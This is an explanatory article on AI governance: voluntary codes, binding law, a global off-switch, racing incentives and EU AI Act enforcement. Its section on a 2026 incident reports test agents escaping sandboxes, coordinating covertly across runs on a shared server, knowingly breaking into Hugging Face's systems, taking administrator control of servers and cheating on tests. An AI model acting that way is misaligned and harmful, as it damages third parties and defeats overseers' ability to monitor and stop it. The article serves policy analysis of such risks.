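# Binding law and a global off-switch for dangerous AI: how they would work and whether they are feasible

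## What voluntary codes, binding law and an off-switch are

Binding AI law and a global off-switch are two proposed ways to control the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Binding law is a statute, regulation or treaty whose breach has legal consequences. A global off-switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop a whole class of AI work worldwide. Little binding AI law exists, and there is no global off-switch. Companies wrote most of the rules for how they build and test their strongest models, and can change those rules. The subject became politically urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

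### How companies make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input to compute an output. To train a model, developers start with random weights, feed in text, measure how badly the model predicts each next fragment, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which sometimes includes cheating. Running the finished model is called inference. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that its outputs take effect as actions.

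A rule of thumb gives the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments. A large model of 2024 had roughly 400 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments of training text, for which the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A leading AI chip of 2023 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a single chip would need some 2,850 years, and 16,000 chips working together would need 65 days. That many chips fill a data centre and draw around 20 megawatts of power. Few companies can make these chips, and an inspector could, in principle, count them.

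Weights are harder to control than chips because they are easy to copy. At two bytes each, the same 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, and running one copy takes a couple of servers rather than a data centre. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot recall the copies. Controls on chips can take effect before a dangerous model exists, but once one does, controls on its weights have to work before the first leak.

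This is why most designs for a global halt start with chips. The *Summary* of a longer paper on AI governance by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls chip monitoring very promising because the supply chain is brittle, and warns that the opportunity would shrink if manufacturing spread. Counting chips shows where someone could train a model, but not what the chips are computing. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that a given capability requires, so MIRI would restrict the publication of some algorithmic research.

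### Promise, statute and treaty

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make or keep. A text that several companies sign is usually called a voluntary code. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Promises are quick to write, and the people who write them know the technology, but an outsider who catches a company breaking one can do little beyond saying so. Voluntary commitments also leave gaps. Many companies have agreed to show new models to US government agencies, but nothing requires them to keep a means of shutting those models off, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

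Under a statute, a legislature, rather than the company, sets the duty, and a regulator or court can fine a company, order it to act or bar it from the market. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. A statute binds companies in the country and can bind foreign companies that want to sell there, but it has little power over other foreign companies.

A treaty binds states, so a treaty on AI would reach companies only if each state passed and enforced matching domestic law. The governments it restrains would also have to consent to it and have some way to check each other's compliance. MIRI cites the START nuclear treaties and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as precedents for rivals agreeing to monitoring and to limits on what they build.

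### Two things that people call an off-switch

The terms "kill switch" and "off-switch" each have two meanings. One is an emergency shutdown, which stops a particular AI system that is doing or threatening serious harm. Powerful systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios points out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Developers therefore combine software that watches for suspicious behaviour, staff who can pause a run, and tools that cut off an agent's access. For instance, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft lets an operator block the credentials of one agent or of an entire company account. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, concerns this kind of shutdown.

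MIRI describes the global off-switch as the infrastructure that would let humanity shut down unsafe AI projects and verify that nobody is secretly continuing them. It distinguishes the switch from a halt, which is a lasting stop to a whole class of AI development or deployment. A government could help build the switch while opposing its use, and MIRI thinks having the option should be uncontroversial. That seems optimistic, because the infrastructure that could enforce a halt could also be used to control who may compute. MIRI itself lists authoritarian lock-in among the outcomes to avoid, though it rates the risk as relatively low if countries build the switch together.

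An emergency shutdown needs someone to notice the trouble and someone with the authority to act, and it may take minutes or days. A global off-switch would take years to build and would need rival powers to agree on definitions, inspections and penalties. Neither can replace the other. A minister who can order one model offline cannot stop a laboratory abroad from training the next one, and a treaty against new training runs leaves existing models running unless it covers them too. Some technology could serve both purposes. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need a cryptographic operating licence to keep running. Whoever controlled the licence renewals could stop one rogue system or every such chip in a country.

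### The dangers, and how far people disagree about them

The proposals respond to three worries: misuse, loss of control and competitive racing. People could use a capable model to attack computer networks or to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Racing occurs because a company or country that slows down to test more carefully may lose ground to one that does not, so each has a reason to move faster than it would if the others held back. Racing makes the first two dangers worse, and it is the main reason supporters of a halt want it to be global.

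Experts disagree about how large these dangers are. MIRI holds that human extinction is the likely default outcome of the current path. 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, considers a global catastrophe from loss of control possible within the next one to ten years. By contrast, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, call the catastrophic-risk narrative scientifically contested and would rather not base policy on it. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose work they were criticising, recorded that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely. It also recorded that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists, so drafters have to write rules without one.

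### The Hugging Face incident of 2026

Before OpenAI decides what safeguards a release needs, it tests how well its models can hack. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents work in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, and OpenAI switches off some of its usual safeguards so that the score reflects the agents' full ability. Some of the tasks may be impossible. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

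The problem began in training, before that test. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in May had tasks that required files they could not access. On 12 May, one agent left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, and agents began using the server to exchange messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. By 26 May, agents had used the same server to access the internet.

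OpenAI had several chances to see what was happening. An internal team observed some of the activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response still had not understood why the message board mattered.

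On 8 July agents found a new way through, rebuilt the board, reached the internet again and began searching for answers to the test. Hugging Face was a plausible place to look because it hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems using login credentials that people had left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. They ran code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. No person directed the steps. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, carried out a smaller share.

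The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at the time of the attack, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put the number involved at about 1,200. That count covers 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as in scope, so it leaves out the warnings of May and June. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the intrusion was probably unauthorised, but went ahead. One paused over this point and resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. The attack was useless even for cheating, because most of the agents already had the hidden answer. They had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, but OpenAI's version made no such check.

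Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system of unknown origin. By then, the company's staff had fixed the vulnerability and rebuilt the affected machines. They had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data, so they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, which complicates the case for banning such models outright.

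OpenAI's decisive alarm came only on 19 July, and it concerned a separate case, in which agents had by then gained administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters. Investigators connected the two cases on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part the next day.

Stopping the test was fairly quick. Staff began to shut down active runs soon after looking into the alarm, and on 20 July they blocked ExploitGym from running at all. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, teams had reported that every workload of the research model's family was closed and its weights were locked away. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the model. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had missed because it carried little traffic. The company needed ten days to switch off one family of models, even though it ran the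 infrastructure itself and did not have to persuade any foreign government.

OpenAI blamed the breach on training and neglect. Reinforcement learning had rewarded some complex cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks and took on goals from one another. The company had also left its monitoring of models' written reasoning switched off for these tests. It calculated that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That probably overstates the monitor's effectiveness, since engineers had improved it with the incident in mind. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and responded with voluntary measures that it can reverse. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, began work on automatic shutdown procedures, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run.

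Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe the attack as the first publicly verified case of AI models carrying out an entire break-in to an uninvolved party's systems on their own. Similar cases soon became public. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure test environments.

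The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts set up by the UN General Assembly the year before, made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. It published the brief on 21 September 2026, two days before a Security Council session on AI. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel first pointed out that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that the three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel made no forecast and no recommendations. In its summary of the brief, *AI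 Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it added that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is an argument for sharing reports across borders.

Tucker and colleagues think the panel misread the case. They argue that the system did what its builders had set it up to do, because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate routes to it and left the rules weak. They also warn against treating an agent's text as evidence of its intentions, and they prefer corporate liability as the remedy. Much in OpenAI's own timeline supports their view, especially the 27 June decision to let the run continue. But agents found a new way out the day after testing resumed on a server that security staff had just repaired. This fits their view less well, because ordinary diligence may not contain a system that finds new flaws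 that quickly. Liability also takes effect largely after the damage is done, and the panel had noted that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover.

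## Judging whether voluntary commitments hold

OpenAI can reverse the measures it took after the Hugging Face incident, and companies can reverse most other safety promises in the industry. Such a promise can fail because nobody can say what would count as breaking it, because outsiders cannot see what the company does, or because the company rewrites it. All three have happened since 2023, though in a few cases a company has held something back to its own disadvantage.

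### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records that eight more companies signed that September and Apple joined the following year. The signatories agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

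Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. The White House created no mechanism to check whether companies complied.

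The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. No other multi-company promise comes as close to a commitment to halt. But each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it.

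President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign. The accord's title is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

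The two-page accord has four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It included no dates. The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the companies agreed to | Dates |
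|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
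| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors and receive their reports | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

A company could meet every December deadline with a team, a contract with an auditor and a published plan, even if no one outside the company had tested anything. It may also struggle to find a competent auditor. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework that also relied on third-party audits, and warned that neither the evaluation methods nor a body of certified assessors existed yet. It expected both to take several years to build.

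The accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn its measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In August 2026 the White House and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but the administration kept the text private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A month later a coalition asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has in effect set up a licensing system without authority from Congress. If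 so, companies bear the burdens of a licence without the published standards and rights of appeal that a licensing statute would normally give them.

### What the compliance scores measure

Wang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to score companies on the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately made each of the 480 scoring decisions, and the whole team settled disagreements.

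Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, which is worrying because weights are easy to copy. Eleven companies scored zero in this area, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

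The high scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated media, but half of them passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

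A low score does not prove a broken promise either, because the researchers counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require publication. A company may have good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. Still, for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

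Wang and colleagues also found the promises hard to interpret. Their two scorers studied the same commitments and searched for the same evidence, but initially agreed on whether a company had kept its word in only 363 of 480 decisions (76%). The hardest to interpret was a commitment "to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children". Meta earned the point on children for its work with child-protection charities, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

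We cannot tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped its members comply, but it seems at least as likely that large developers with established safety teams were already doing much of this work. The highest-scoring company's agents broke into Hugging Face a year and a half later. The study measured published evidence of good practice, which is a poor guide to whether on-call staff will stop a suspicious test run.

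The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much tighter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In both 2025 editions, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company earned more than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. Grading lets experts judge whether a company's plan would work, which a checklist does not show. But the grades also depend heavily on how dangerous the graders think AI is, and experts disagree about that.

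It is easier to check whether companies have published the safety frameworks they promised in the Seoul commitments than to judge their conduct. By the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then had published a framework. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring them. Both sides had a case, since the Seoul text promises transparency but sets no date for it. As far as outsiders can tell, no signatory has ever stopped a model under the clause on intolerable risk. This could be because no model has come close to posing such a risk, or because the companies set their thresholds too high for any model so far to reach.

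### How the promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic wrote the first major safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with levels of protection. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models reached a new capability level before the matching protections were ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

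Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when it announced the third version of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

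Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reasoning is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models.

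On automated AI research, the policy recommends much stricter measures for the industry than Anthropic plans to take alone. Once AI can replace its researchers or greatly speed up progress, the company plans to run ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports that an outside expert reviews. Under the industry recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It should also show that malicious insiders could not do so, and its controls should bind even the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet this stricter standard alone, but it will try to if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

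This is a reasonable argument, and a promise that a company knows it would break is not worth much. But Anthropic conceded in the same document that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before it had been tested. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the change as a breach, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments deserve trust. Strictly speaking, Anthropic broke no rule, because it had always called the policy a living document, and it published five versions between February and July 2026 alone. But competition is the pressure a pause promise most needs to withstand, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for removing the promise.

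Other developers had already made their frameworks conditional on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind's looser framework of February 2025 described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

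### A threshold that the company measures itself

A framework with no promise to pause can still bind a company a little if crossing a threshold obliges it to do more. Much then depends on who decides whether the company has crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the company crosses one such threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling means achieving two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and use it three times as efficiently, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold.

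In the public version of its August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

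METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face agents, read both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A difference of 0.03 is tiny for a quantity this hard to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

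On the same day, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Readers cannot check much of the basis for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

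The episode counts both for and against self-regulation. Anthropic gave METR, a critical reviewer, extensive private data and let it publish its disagreement. In a May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. But Anthropic also wrote the threshold, made the first measurement, chose the wording that the public saw and decided what METR could reveal. Its reason for the redactions may well be sincere, in which case the evidence that outsiders need to judge the promise would also help rivals race.

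### The incentive to race

A simple game shows why companies that would all prefer a slower pace may still race. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. Holding back means taking the time to test and secure a model before building the next one. The first number in each pair is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B holds back | B races |
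|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A public promise to hold back changes nothing by itself, because neither company loses anything by breaking it.

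Now suppose that a company that races faces a penalty *F*, and that the chance of anyone catching it is *p*. On average racing costs it *p* × *F*. Against a rival that holds back, A compares 3 with 4 − *pF*. Against a rival that races, it compares 0 with 1 − *pF*. In both cases holding back becomes the better choice when

*p* × *F* > 1

The penalty *F* has to exceed 2 if the chance of detection *p* is one in two, and 10 if it is one in ten. A penalty of 10 is more than twice the best outcome in the game. Weak monitoring therefore requires penalties so large that a government may hesitate to impose them. For a voluntary promise, *F* is mostly embarrassment and the occasional resignation, and *p* is low when the company controls what outsiders see.

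A conditional promise like Anthropic's can do better without any fine. Suppose that A holds back as long as it believes B is doing the same, and races as soon as it catches B cheating. B gets 3 if it holds back. If it cheats, it gets 4 when A doesn't notice and 1 when A does. If A notices with probability *q*, cheating gets B an average of 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 whenever *q* is above one third. This supports conditional promises if the companies can see into one another's work. Secrecy like that around the METR assessment lowers *q*.

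The result also assumes that A can catch up at once. If B kept part of its lead after A noticed, and so got 2.5 instead of 1, *q* would have to exceed two thirds. A bigger prize for racing alone would make the commitment even harder to sustain. If that prize were 10 rather than 4, the expected penalty for racing against a rival that held back would have to exceed 7. A prize that large may be realistic, because a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could turn a short lead into a long one.

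Real companies differ from the two in the game. A careless developer can lose customers after an accident, and some founders and employees care about safety for its own sake. If these concerns lower the value of racing alone below 3, a company will hold back whenever it trusts its rival to do the same, even without a penalty. Some developers may be in this position. But there are more than two developers, in more than one country, and the least cautious can pressure the others to move faster.

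### The case for voluntary codes

Companies can adopt a voluntary code in weeks. Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, six companies signed an accord that addresses models hacking into other systems. By then, Anthropic and Meta had reported incidents of their own. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. Safety tests fixed by statute in 2023 would have covered little about agents that leave notes for one another on a server.

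The people who write the codes also know things that legislators do not. Anthropic could define a threshold for automated research because its staff see how much of their work AI does. Even Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the 2023 commitments, grant that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and keep to one standard across several legal systems. They proposed improving the commitments by making them more precise, aiming them at the companies they apply to, and opening them to public checking, for instance through a report six months after signing.

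Some of these experiments later become law. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This is probably the strongest point in favour of voluntary codes, because even a weak promise can be a useful draft for legislation. But where a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can reduce its legal duty by weakening the framework.

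Companies do sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI's training pause is the clearest case of a frontier developer saying it had stopped part of its work for safety reasons, but the pause came after the Hugging Face incident had caused harm. Anthropic acted earlier with its model Mythos, which it gave only to a small group of trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was adding 150 more organisations to the group. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the release, but it did not stop development.

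Defenders also point out that breaking a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that mislead their customers about something that matters to them. It has long applied this power to privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order. It also applies the same law to claims about AI. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service.

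That case concerned a product that allegedly did not do what the sellers claimed. Safety pledges are harder to enforce in this way. A developer that advertised a programme for detecting insider threats and had none would be open to legal action, but one that promised to advance AI safety research would not, because almost anything counts as keeping that promise. The agency would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, who may never have read a safety framework. The law punishes deception, so a regulator would have little basis for acting against a company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did in February.

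Enforcement would also depend on the politics of the day. Defenders of voluntary codes would rely on the FTC to hold companies to their safety promises. But in 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states risk federal action for deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

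## What the European Union's AI Act can compel

The EU's AI Act has two advantages over voluntary promises: a company cannot rewrite its duties when a rival pulls ahead, and a regulator can demand evidence that the company would rather keep private. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). That is largely true of models on sale in Europe, but much less certain for models still in testing, such as the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

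### Which models face the strictest duties

The Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a stricter set for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 2024 model in the earlier example used 3.6 times that amount, and would have passed the threshold after 18 days of training on its 16,000 chips.

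The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. When notifying, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

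The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It weighs criteria such as benchmark results, the model's size and the number of business users. This lets the Commission keep designating capable models as better algorithms reduce the compute that developers need.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This exempts thousands of small firms from providers' obligations, but also anyone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, because that takes far less compute.

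### What the law requires and what the Code adds

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this, but not if their model poses systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
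- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. For instance, it gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies either way. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign have to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

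A company that signs the Code could follow it and still break the law. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, following a code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Commission must, however, take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. Signatories still write their own safety frameworks and decide what level of risk they accept, but the law lets a regulator ask for their reasoning and challenge it.

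### The Commission's powers, step by step

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It still says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those are not enough.

The European Commission's first formal power is to demand the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance (*Article 91* in the Commission's consolidated text). It has to state its purpose and set a deadline. An incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

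*Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers go well beyond the 2023 White House commitments.

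The Commission can also require changes. *Article 93* in the European Commission's text allows it to "request" that a provider reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has already raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Oddly, the text doesn't require such a finding for these harsher measures, only that they be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would still want strong evidence before it removed a major product, because the company could challenge the decision in court. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

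A provider that refuses a request faces a fine. *Article 101* in the European Commission's text sets the maximum for a provider with worldwide annual turnover *T* at

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

The percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings with the provider and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

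For a company of any size above the crossover, the maximum fine equals about eleven days of sales. As in the racing game above, the chance of having to pay also matters. If the company with €40 billion in turnover put the chance of paying the maximum fine at one in four, its expected loss would be €300 million, and it might gain more than that by releasing a model early. The Act also bases the maximum on turnover from the previous financial year, so if sales have since tripled, the maximum is only 1% of current turnover.

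A ban on all its models would cost the same company far more than the fine. If a fifth of its sales came from the EU, it would lose €8 billion a year. So the threat of a ban probably gives the Commission more influence than the fine does, at least over companies that sell a lot in Europe.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has mostly asked for information. By late September 2026 it had sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers. Soares reports that these covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Separately, the Commission pressed companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

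In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests let the regulator insist on information that a company could choose to leave out of a voluntary disclosure.

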